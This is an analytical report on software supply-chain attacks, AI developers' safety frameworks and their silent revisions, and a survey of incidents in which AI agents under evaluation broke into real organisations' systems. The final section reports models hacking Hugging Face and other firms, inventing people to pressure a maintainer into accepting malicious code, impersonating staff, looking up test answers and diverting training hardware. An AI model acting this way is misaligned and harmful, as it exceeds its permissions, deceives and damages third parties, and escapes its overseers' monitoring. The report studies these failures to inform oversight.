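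This is the only case where release pace played a part. LiteLLM normally required approval from an account tied to a physical device in its office. That week it had let any two engineers start and approve a release so that it could publish more often, and the attacker had two engineers' tokens. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the usual requirement anyway, so the relaxed rule mainly made the attack quieter. Outsiders could see the extra releases, but not that the company had relaxed its approval rule to make them.

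LiteLLM's disclosure looked good. Its website has 17 posts labelled as incident reports, and many describe ordinary faults in detail. In one from September, the company said it had failed to catch a defect it could have caught. This frankness helped customers respond in October, but it did not show that the company had cancelled every leaked key.

### What the victims alone can't show

All eight cases are in the table because an attack succeeded in planting malicious code. This selection on the outcome leaves out packages that escaped attack, so the table can't yield a likelihood ratio.

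Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of attacked packages have one maintainer, but so do 60% of all packages. Having one maintainer is then only weak evidence that a package will be attacked. Because attacks are so rare, the share among packages that weren't attacked is also about 60%, so having one maintainer is about 1.33 times as common among attacked packages as among the rest (80 divided by 60). If one package in 1,000 is attacked each year, learning that a package has a single maintainer raises its estimated risk from 0.1% to about 0.13%.

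The real share is close to the invented one. In 2025 the security researcher Josh Bressers found that about half of the roughly 13,000 most downloaded npm packages had one maintainer, so even if every attacked package in that group had a single maintainer, the ratio could not exceed about 2. Only two or three of the eight attacks in the table hit a project that depended on one person. That doesn't show that attackers prefer lone maintainers, nor does it show that lone maintainers are safer, since the cases are few and hand-picked, and some involve companies.

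Some rarer features may be more informative. Zahan and others examined 1.63 million npm packages in *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (2022).

| Feature | Share of all packages | Share of known malicious packages |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a script automatically on installation | 2.2% | 93.9% |
| A maintainer's email address uses an expired web domain | About 0.5% | Not measured |

The ratio for install scripts is about 43, far higher than for any cultural signal. However, attackers usually write the script as part of the attack. PyPI notes that most malware arrives in new packages created for the purpose, which is different from malicious code in an established package. A new install script is therefore a good reason to inspect a release before using it, but it doesn't help predict which honest project will be compromised next.

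The expired domains are closer to an advance warning, because anyone who buys one can receive the maintainer's email and reset the password. If even 5% of hijacked packages had this weakness beforehand, the ratio would be about 10. Nobody seems to have measured that share.

Hindsight bias makes the victims' records look worse than they are. People who know how something ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described little-known historical events to volunteers. Those who learned the outcome judged it more likely than those who did not, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew.

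In 2019 a researcher told SolarWinds that one of its passwords, "solarwinds123", was on a public website. There is no evidence that the attackers used the password, though almost every account of the attack mentions it. Similarly, Jia Tan had replaced a function in another project, libarchive, with a less secure one in 2021, and libarchive's reviewers approved the change. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* says it is still uncertain whether the change, which looks sinister now, had anything to do with xz.

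*Beneath the Mask* (2025) says that nobody had yet tried to automatically detect behaviour like Jia Tan's in other projects. False alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose one in 10,000 keen newcomers is an attacker, and a detector catches 90% of attackers while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. More than 99% of the people it flagged would be innocent, and accusing them would drive away the help that maintainers like Collin need.

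The record also leaves out attacks that nobody has discovered. Freund found the xz backdoor partly by luck, and a slightly faster version might still be spreading undetected. If undiscovered attacks rely more on patient deception and less on stolen tokens, for example, the known cases exaggerate the importance of tokens.

### Publishing rights, accounts and build settings

Structural facts explain these attacks much better than cultural impressions do. In every case the attacker gained control of an account or a build process, and where the method is documented, it involved a particular credential, person or setting. This is partly true by definition, since nobody can tamper with an official release without controlling some part of how it is made. But outsiders can still use these facts to decide what to ask about, which they can't do with hype or a new name.

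The number of maintainers is the hardest of these facts to interpret. A lone volunteer is easier to wear down, but each extra person with publishing rights is another account to steal. The 2022 npm study also counted having too many maintainers as a weakness. A customer relies on far more people than one project's page lists. *Small World with High Risks*, a 2019 study of npm by Markus Zimmermann and others, found that installing an average package meant trusting 39 maintainers. If each had a 0.1% chance of losing their account in a year (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would lose it would be almost 4%. It is therefore more useful to know whether one person, or one stolen account, can publish a release without anyone else's approval.

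Attackers got in through weak account protection or unsafe build settings in most of the recent attacks, so these are a better explanation than culture. They are also easier to correct. PyPI recommends hardware keys and a separate short-lived credential for each release, so that a stolen credential soon becomes useless. LiteLLM adopted short-lived credentials after March, but they did not help in October because the attacker took over the official release process.

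Leftover credentials appear in three of the eight cases. The SpotBugs token still worked after about three months and LiteLLM's master key after four and a half, and Aqua missed some of the credentials it meant to replace. Three cases are too few to calculate anything from, and many companies with old credentials have never been attacked. Still, customers of a supplier that has just announced a leak should ask whether it has cancelled every credential the intruder could have reached, and who checked, because a good answer would be more reassuring than a well-written apology.

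The cases can't show whether culture matters as an underlying cause. A company may cancel leaked keys promptly because its managers care about security, in which case culture is the real cause and the prompt cancellation is its visible result. Testing this would require recording the habits of a sample of similar projects before any attack, then waiting several years. The cases also can't show which of the companies training large AI models is most at risk, since outsiders can't see who can publish their software or copy their models.

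Attackers can compromise a developer with excellent habits through somebody else's build process. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of TanStack, a popular set of JavaScript libraries. The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm* explains that they took over the project's legitimate release process partway through a build, without stealing an npm password. The attack affected two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the company found no evidence of access to user data or changes to its software, but still replaced the certificates that prove its Mac applications are genuine. An outsider could not have inferred from OpenAI's culture that TanStack's release process was unsafe. OpenAI's own precautions helped only afterwards, by limiting what the attackers could reach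 from those two devices.

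## Disclosure habits: what published safety documents reveal

Outsiders can read what an AI developer publishes about its precautions, though they can't see who can copy its models. These documents include its safety framework and its reports on individual models, usually called model cards or system cards. A developer that revises its framework may also publish a changelog, which lists the changes, or a redline, which marks every altered word.

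Several groups of researchers now score these documents. The resulting rankings mostly measure disclosure, though headlines tend to present them as rankings of safety. The scores alone don't show whether companies that disclose more also have fewer incidents.

### What the scores count

For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) looked for 100 items of information about each company: 34 about how it built its main model, 30 about the model itself and 36 about the model's distribution and use. The researchers asked companies to submit their own reports, and gathered the information themselves for six companies. Many of the items, such as water use and the sources of training data, have little to do with accidents or break-ins.

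Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They based the scores only on the frameworks themselves. A framework scores 0% on any criterion it doesn't mention, and firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* turned eight promises from 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence.

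The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, had seven outside experts grade companies in six areas for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), though not every expert graded every area. The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June. The experts decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Score | Companies | Typical result | Lowest | Highest |
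|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency (Wan and colleagues) | 13 | Average of just over 40 out of 100 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 | IBM, 95 |
| Frameworks (Stelling and colleagues) | 12 | Median of 18% | Cohere, 8% | Anthropic, 34% |
| White House promises | 16 | Average of 53% | Apple, 13% | OpenAI, 83% |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | 9 | Middle company got D− | Mistral, F | Anthropic, C+ |

The average transparency score had been 58 a year earlier. Wan and colleagues had since rewritten many of the questions and added companies such as xAI, so the fall probably overstates how much behaviour changed. But Mistral's score fell by 37 points and Meta's by 29, while Amazon's fell by only 2 on the same new questions, so some companies do seem to have become more secretive.

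The frameworks score low partly because the criteria are demanding, as they come from industries with decades of practice. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best provision any of the twelve companies had adopted on each criterion. Companies could therefore promise much more using only provisions that already exist.

### When an unpublished practice scores zero

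A transparency index measures disclosure, so it should give no credit for a practice that nobody has disclosed. But this rule can mislead people who read the score as a measure of safety. In the White House study, 11 of the 16 companies, including Apple, Meta and Nvidia, scored zero for protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. It is hard to believe that none of them restricts who can copy such valuable files. They had promised the White House to protect the weights, but not to publish how, and a detailed description might help a thief.

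The scoring can also err in a company's favour. Companies averaged 92% for watermarking, which helps people recognise AI-generated images and sound, largely because those that make no image or audio models got full marks automatically.

Scores also depend on effort and writing style. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher than those that left the work to Wan and colleagues. Amazon's framework got 74% for security measures after describing them over nearly three pages, down to the encryption standards. xAI's got 0% because the company wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". An outsider can reasonably prefer Amazon's answer, which an auditor could check, but the gap in scores doesn't show how much harder Amazon's systems are to break into.

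The Future of Life Institute acknowledges it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Its index also counts whether a company answered the institute's survey. xAI had answered before but didn't this time, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Some of that fall may reflect less cooperation rather than weaker precautions.

Rankings depend on what the scorers count. Meta beat Google DeepMind on its framework, 21% to 20%, because it made more explicit commitments, but the index's experts, who also considered research and testing, put Google DeepMind clearly ahead. SaferAI, which scored the frameworks, also had a possible conflict of interest because it had helped to write the one from G42, an Emirati company that came third. SaferAI disclosed this and published its reasoning for every score so that readers can check it.

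### Safety culture on paper

Stelling and colleagues also looked for signs of culture. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for building awareness of risk into everyday work. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, for promising to make risk awareness part of engineers' daily routines, interview engineering teams about early warning signs and hold regular safety drills.

These marks show what companies think belongs in a framework, which may differ a lot from how their staff behave. xAI got 50% on the same criterion, partly for writing that it might survey employees about future developments in AI. It also got 50% for its leaders' stated commitment to safety and 75% for protecting whistleblowers. Seven months later, the index's reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. They also thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable as written, but that the company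 had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

This fits the injury research, in which workers' view of their managers' commitment to safety predicted later accidents better than their view of the written procedures did. The institute warns that its method may undervalue safety culture because culture is hard to measure. Outsiders should therefore be wary of concluding that a developer's culture is poor just because its framework barely mentions culture.

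### Missing and late reports

A missing model report is more informative when the developer had promised one. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing test results. In August it published the card and adopted a new framework that dropped the specific capability thresholds in its earlier draft. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 already exceeded those thresholds on tests of hacking ability.

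xAI may have had a good reason. The draft thresholds could have been so low that they flagged harmless models, for example. But it published no explanation, and a company that drops a limit its product has just passed should expect people to assume the worst.

Other cases are harder to judge. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI issued no system card for GPT-4.1 that April, saying the model was not at the frontier. Both companies could argue that they had followed their own rules, since they decide which releases count as experimental or frontier. A customer would learn more by asking when testing finished than by counting the days until the report appeared.

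### Tracking 710 commitments

A framework's current text doesn't show what the developer used to promise. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and whatever each developer published about its revisions. For the seven developers with at least two versions, Zhu traced commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Any statement that bound the developer to a practice, however weakly, counted as a commitment. This produced 710 commitments, including new ones.

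About 480 of the 710 commitments were new or had changed materially. A change was material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firmly they were bound, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a bad result. Replacing "we will" with "we may" was therefore material, but rewording a sentence at the same strength was not.

Zhu then asked whether somebody who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn that a commitment had changed, and in which direction. Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account. Of their 392 material changes, the accounts fully identified 140. For another 134, they mentioned the subject but not what had happened to it. They didn't mention the remaining 118 at all. This gives two rates of silent revision:

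strict rate = (134 + 118) ÷ 392 = 64%

lenient rate = 118 ÷ 392 = 30%

Google DeepMind's framework is an example of partial disclosure. One of its thresholds had been AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020–2024. The new version compared progress with "historical rates" and gave no number. The announcement said the company had "sharpened" its definitions, so readers knew roughly where to look but were unlikely to guess that a definition had become vaguer. OpenAI did not disclose its change at all. It had promised to keep enabling researchers and governments to test its models, and it replaced this promise with a clause that left outside testing to its discretion. None of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned the change.

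### Which developers and which changes

The last column of this table leaves out new commitments.

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
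| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
| xAI, four revisions | 88 | No account | No account | 65% |

xAI is the least transparent of the seven here, because it explained none of its four revisions. The differences between the others are less reliable, since most of them rest on one revision each. Google DeepMind's two revisions differ more from each other than Anthropic's do from OpenAI's.

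Long explanations didn't help much. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words and left two-thirds of the changes incompletely identified, while Google DeepMind did best with 358 words about version 3.1. A redline is more dependable. Anthropic has published one for most of its recent revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest. Zhu checked one of the redlined revisions and found five material changes. The redline marked all five, but Anthropic's two written summaries left two incompletely identified. But a redline marks a spelling correction as prominently as a dropped promise.

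Overall, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them into another document. That figure excludes 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's revision. If every new commitment counted as an improvement, just under half of all material changes would count as weakening. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another. Excluding those mixed cases lowers the share from 75% to 70%.

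The count also gives every change equal weight. Microsoft's decision to discuss improvements to its framework every twelve months instead of every six counts as one weakening. Anthropic had pledged to pause if its safety procedures fell behind, and replacing that pledge with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" also counts as one. Zhu's percentages therefore don't measure how much less safe the revised policies are. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who judged the documents separately, also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as the voluntary system eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

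Developers were also less clear about weakening their commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, against 52% of strengthenings. The account of Google DeepMind's move from version 3.0 to 3.1 fully identified eight of the ten strengthenings but none of the six weakenings. On the lenient measure, 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent. So developers were about equally likely to leave out either kind of change altogether, but when they weakened a commitment, they more often named the subject without saying which way it had changed.

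The gap ran the same way in seven of the eight revisions. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 7% of the time, and several revisions had only two to four strengthenings to compare, so the finding is plausible but not firm. Zhu thinks it fits decoupling better than simple oversight, but does not claim that anyone meant to conceal the changes; the people who write a changelog may just be proudest of what they added.

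Candour about a change doesn't make the change safe. Meta stated plainly in its changelog that it had replaced "Do not release" with a weaker rule, "Deploy with mitigations", as its response to a high-risk model.

### How far to trust the coding

A Claude model did the first round of coding, quoting from both versions for each change. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 rows individually and a sample of the rest. Claude models repeated the coding three times, and Zhu re-examined the 249 rows where any of these runs disagreed with the existing codes.

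The re-examination lowered one of the main results, the lenient rate, from 53% to 30%, mainly because Zhu moved many changes from "silent" to "partly announced". The strict rate counts both kinds as silent, so it fell only from 67% to 64%.

Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed almost perfectly with Zhu's codes on whether a change was material. On whether the developer had announced it, agreement was about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partly announced. The two models' strict rates on that sample were 52% and 55%, against 58% for Zhu's codes, so the broad result holds, but the exact percentages aren't very reliable.

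Only Zhu checked the codes by hand, and Zhu had written the rules and expected to find silent changes. Models from one family may also make the same mistakes. Since Claude is Anthropic's product, another person or a rival company's model would have been a better check on the figures for Anthropic and its competitors. Zhu has published the documents and codes, so someone else could do this with fairly little effort.

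The rates also depend on the unit of counting. Zhu recalculated them by section, treating a whole section of a framework as announced if the developer had fully identified any change in it. The strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

### Do disclosures predict incidents?

Accounting researchers have tested whether ordinary companies' risk disclosures predict security breaches. American public companies must describe their main risks in annual reports to the SEC, and many mention cyberattacks. In *The Association Between the Disclosure and the Realization of Information Security Risk Factors* (2013), Wang, Kannan and Ulmer trained a model to predict, from the wording of these passages, which companies would later appear in news reports of a breach. It was right about 77% of the time. Companies that described steps to reduce the risk were less likely to have a reported breach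 afterwards.

The 77% figure is less useful than it sounds. Suppose the model correctly classified 77% of the companies that were later breached and 77% of those that weren't. The likelihood ratio of a flag would be 77 divided by 23, or about 3.3, so a flag would raise a company's estimated risk of a breach from 1% to just over 3%. That is better than most signals in this field, but most of the companies flagged would still not be breached.

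Later research found that other details also predict breaches. *Trade Secrets and Cyber Security Breaches* (Ettredge, Guo and Li, 2018) found that companies that mentioned having trade secrets had more breaches afterwards. These companies were probably targeted more because they had more worth stealing. *Cybersecurity Risk* (Florackis, Louca, Michaely and Weber, 2023) found that companies were more likely to be attacked in the future if the wording of their disclosures resembled that of companies that had been hacked.

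Whether disclosure predicts more or fewer breaches thus seems to depend on its content. Breaches were less common when disclosures described precautions and more common when they described something attractive to thieves. An AI developer that writes at length about its models' hacking abilities may simply have models that are good at hacking, and it could still be more careful than a rival that writes nothing.

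No published study appears to have tested whether any disclosure score predicts security incidents or safety failures at AI developers. The July index comes closest to a test. It ranked Anthropic and OpenAI first and second out of nine companies, using evidence up to 3 June, and the models that became known that summer for breaking into other organisations' systems were theirs. If the rankings were unrelated to incidents, the chance that those two companies would be the top two is 1 in 36.

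The episode shows that a high grade was no guarantee against a serious failure a few weeks later, though not that good grades cause break-ins. Both companies have very capable agents, which gives them more exposure. There may also be a reporting effect like the one Edmondson found in hospitals, since a more secretive company's incidents might still be unknown.

A proper test would score the documents before the incidents happened, look for incidents the same way at every company, and adjust for exposure. Even then, with only twelve published frameworks, a correlation would need to be stronger than about 0.58 to be statistically significant. That is more than twice the correlation between safety climate and later injuries.

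### When publication becomes compulsory

Publishing a framework used to be voluntary. Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers of the most capable models to publish one. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, so a late report may now be illegal. Fines run up to $1 million per violation, including violations of the developer's own framework.

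The EU has a code of practice that developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must review their safety framework at least once a year, explain in a changelog how and why it has changed, and send each update to the AI Office within five business days.

Once the law requires developers to have a safety framework, outsiders can infer little about a company from the fact that it has one. The same is true when large customers demand one. But a missing framework becomes stronger evidence of carelessness than it was before the law. For example, if 99% of careful developers and 90% of careless ones comply, a careless developer is ten times as likely as a careful one to lack a framework.

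Since nearly every large developer will comply, outsiders have to look at what the framework contains. A useful commitment specifies what the developer will measure, what result will trigger action, who decides and what they must then do. Outsiders could at least argue about whether AI progress had doubled relative to 2020–2024, but nobody can show that a company has broken a promise to keep risk "acceptable" if the company alone decides what that means.

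A safety commitment can be precise and still be weak. xAI once promised to keep its models' dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK. Anyone could have checked that, but a model that lied 49% of the time would have passed. xAI has since replaced the number with a general statement about acceptable risk, which is harder to check and may be stricter or laxer.

Fines may make specific promises rarer, because a developer that can be punished for breaking its own framework has good reason to promise less, or to write "may" where it used to write "will". Zhu's figures show no sudden change. Weakenings made up 78% of the changes to existing commitments in versions published before the California law took effect and 72% afterwards. But it is too early to tell, and companies could have prepared for the law before it applied.

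The duty to explain revisions hasn't obviously made them clearer either. The strict rate of silent revision was 60% for the three explained revisions before 2026 and 67% for the five since. Both regimes require developers to explain a revision, but not to list every commitment that changed. A developer can satisfy them with a phrase such as Microsoft's "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", which doesn't mention that reviews would become half as frequent. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction. That seems sensible, because developers already know what they changed and the list would take little extra work.

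Until then, outsiders should keep their own copies so they can compare the old and new texts themselves. Anthropic's separate compliance framework has a changelog covering four versions, but Zhu could find only the newest version on the website that hosts it. Meta once replaced its framework without changing the version number, and the new text no longer covered models that only matched the most advanced ones.

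Even a complete revision history doesn't show whether the company does what it has written. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, recommended a "trust but verify" approach that combines publication with independent checks and whistleblower protections. Outside checks may soon become more common. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

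Independent auditors could examine what companies have good reason not to publish, including who can copy the model weights. The scope of their work will matter as much as their independence. Under the framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year, but these would check only whether it had followed its procedures, not whether the procedures worked.

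## The incident record of AI developers

Several AI developers have had serious failures since the start of 2025, so outsiders can now compare the signals from a developer's visible culture with what happened. This section covers security incidents first, then safety failures.

### Exposed data and keys

In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek became famous for a model that rivalled OpenAI's at a much lower cost. Wiz, a cloud security firm, checked DeepSeek's defences and within minutes found a database that anyone on the internet could read and control without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it.

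The excitement came first, but it was also why Wiz was looking, so this case is only weak evidence that hype is a warning sign. An obscure company with the same open database might never have made the news. A better sign was that DeepSeek was hard to contact. According to WIRED's *Exposed DeepSeek Database Revealed Chat Prompts and Internal Data*, the Wiz researchers weren't sure how to report the flaw. Anyone can check whether a company gives an address for security reports, but many young companies probably don't give one, so a missing address would hardly have singled out DeepSeek.

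A leak at xAI lasted longer. An employee had posted a key on GitHub that gave access to some of the company's private models. The security firm GitGuardian warned the employee on 2 March 2025, but the journalist Brian Krebs reported that the key still worked on 30 April.

At Meta, an AI agent posted wrong technical advice where other staff could see it. An employee followed the advice, and staff could then temporarily see sensitive data they had no permission to view. *Meta rogue ai agent security incident* reports that Meta gave the case its second-highest severity rating, and that a company spokesperson said a human could have given the same bad advice.

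Nothing public seems to have pointed to the Meta case. In the other two cases, outsiders could see the weakness directly, so they did not need to infer it from the company's culture.

### Agents that attacked real systems

The most serious known safety failure began when OpenAI tested its agents' hacking ability without the safeguards it puts on public products. In July 2026, hundreds of these agents attacked Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that the attackers were its own agents until 20 July. It has since acknowledged that early signs could have prompted a faster response.

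OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to examine its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of a total of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment, had left a connection open. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

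Irregular also tested Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) quotes Meta as saying a "misconfiguration" in Irregular's testing let the model onto the internet, where it exploited a flaw in another company's service. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cites an unnamed source who said the model also changed that company's internal systems. Meta had not confirmed this, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*.

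On 28 July the UK's AI Security Institute discovered that agents in one of its tests had been acting against real people and organisations since 25 July. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Its incident report lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 offered malicious code to an open-source project and invented people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, much as the accounts around Jia Tan had pressured Lasse Collin. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

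Comparable cases at other developers are less well documented. AI Incident Database's *Google DeepMind* lists one from October 2026 that involved Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Trajectory Labs, a safety-testing firm, had given agents an impossible task, and the agents tried to break into the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated its staff. ComplexDiscovery describes a milder case at the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3 model looked up the answers to a hacking test on a public site. A footnote in Allens' *AI models broke out of a testing environment* (2026) mentions ROME, an experimental agent at Alibaba that diverted graphics chips during its training. xAI's best-known failure was of a different kind. In July 2025 its chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public posts on X, and the company blamed a faulty update.

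| Case | How it came to light | Earlier public signals |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | The victim noticed, and OpenAI later traced the attack to its agents | Former staff had criticised its safety culture, but not its monitoring of tests |
| Anthropic, three break-ins | Its own review, after OpenAI's disclosure | It had dropped a pledge to pause, which had no link to test environments |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | A press report and Meta's confirmation | It had weakened its framework and disclosed less, with no link to outside testers |
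| Anthropic and OpenAI models, UK institute | The institute's security monitoring | None known |
| Google, Epoch AI | A public account that included Epoch's findings | None known |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K3 | The firm that tested the model | None known |
| Alibaba, ROME | Alibaba's own researchers | None known |
| xAI, Grok | Anyone on X could read the posts | A similar failure two months earlier |

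The xAI case had the clearest advance warning. In May 2025, Grok's replies on unrelated subjects had mentioned "white genocide" in South Africa, after what xAI called an unauthorised change to its instructions. That made a second failure to control changes to a public chatbot easier to expect than the first. This fits the research on employee reviews, in which past violations predicted later ones better than anything employees wrote.

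The signals for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are much vaguer. Someone who distrusted OpenAI because of the 2024 resignations would have been right to expect trouble, but could not have predicted what kind.

### One supplier, several developers

Irregular's part in these cases makes them harder to use as evidence about the developers. An Irregular spokesperson said the Meta incident arose from the same problem as Anthropic's. OpenAI has also reported that its models reached the public internet in tests by outside firms, and ComplexDiscovery links one of those cases to Irregular. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that internet access was unintentionally available in a few of its tests. Three developers with different reputations thus had incidents through the same supplier, which comparing their cultures could not have predicted.

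US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive that the Muse Spark incident raised fundamental questions about the company's containment, monitoring and decisions to reduce safeguards. The questions are fair because Meta chose the contractor and could have checked its work. But a fault in a contractor's network is weaker evidence about Meta's own engineers than a fault in Meta's network would be, and the same reasoning applies to Anthropic.

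Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* warned early on that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. Later cases make a pattern more plausible, although some share a cause and others differ substantially. OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed environment, the models in Irregular's tests got out of one that was already open, and the UK institute had opened its environment on purpose.

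### Good grades and long records

Anthropic and OpenAI ranked highest in the July 2026 AI Safety Index, but they also have the most serious known incidents. Mistral ranked last and appears in none of the cases above. An outsider could conclude that the grades are useless, or even that higher grades indicate worse safety.

Developers score well on the index for research, published policies and cooperation, but none of these ensured that anyone was watching the agents during tests. OpenAI didn't know for a week what its agents had done, and Anthropic's earliest incidents went unnoticed for about three months. Greater candour may explain why the public heard about these lapses, but not why they happened.

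Alternatively, large, closely watched and franker companies may have more *known* incidents. Anthropic's review is the best evidence for this reading. The victims Anthropic reached had not noticed anything, so its three break-ins might still be unknown if it had not searched its records. Some companies with clean records may not have looked for incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies.

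A developer's incident count also depends on how widely its models are used and how capable they are. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, puts the share of deployments that rely on three providers at over 80%. Even if every developer were equally careful, those three would account for most incidents. Testers choose the strongest models for hacking tests, and a model that can't hack won't break into anything, however badly its developer supervises it.

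Both readings are probably partly right. To separate them, someone would have to search every developer's records in the same way. Anthropic has encouraged others to do similar reviews, but no other developer appears to have published a comparable count. Anthropic found incidents in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. If a rival had twice that rate but reviewed only 10,000 runs, it would expect 0.85 runs with incidents and, assuming the runs were independent, would have a 43% chance of finding none. In that case, it could truthfully announce that a thorough review had found no incidents.

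Even rates are hard to compare across tests. The UK institute found unsanctioned actions in 1 run in 12, about 1,900 times Anthropic's rate, but it let its agents use the internet and sometimes misconfigured the task so that it appeared to have no permitted solution. Within that test, 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included unsanctioned actions, against 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts don't establish a sevenfold difference between the two developers' models, because the nine runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one long line of activity by a single agent, and some later agents found and reused what earlier ones had left behind.

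### What incident databases count

A researcher might hope to avoid these problems by using a public database of AI incidents. The Stanford AI Index recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Williams and Scurrell (2026), who cite these figures in *The Watchtower Imperative*, consider them severe underestimates.

The incident totals don't account for how much AI is used, so they can rise even when the rate of incidents falls. Incidents rose by 55% in 2025, but Trout and colleagues report that business spending on the most capable AI more than quadrupled, so incidents per dollar fell by about 60%. That doesn't show that AI became safer, because business spending is a poor measure of exposure for a count that includes, for example, harm to teenagers from chatbots.

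The databases also mix very different events. Among the incidents that the AI Incident Database lists for Google DeepMind as a developer are the following:

- Google's claim, in a lawsuit, that a fraud network used Gemini to help build fake websites
- a software suite for scammers that reportedly used AI
- a disruption at the US National Security Agency while it was repairing flaws that researchers had reportedly investigated with AI
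- the Epoch AI case

Only the last incident involves an agent that went beyond its task. The first two are misuse by criminals, and the third may be a side effect of finding flaws before attackers did. The amount of press coverage doesn't reflect an incident's relevance either. The database holds 14 reports on the NSA disruption and six on Epoch AI.

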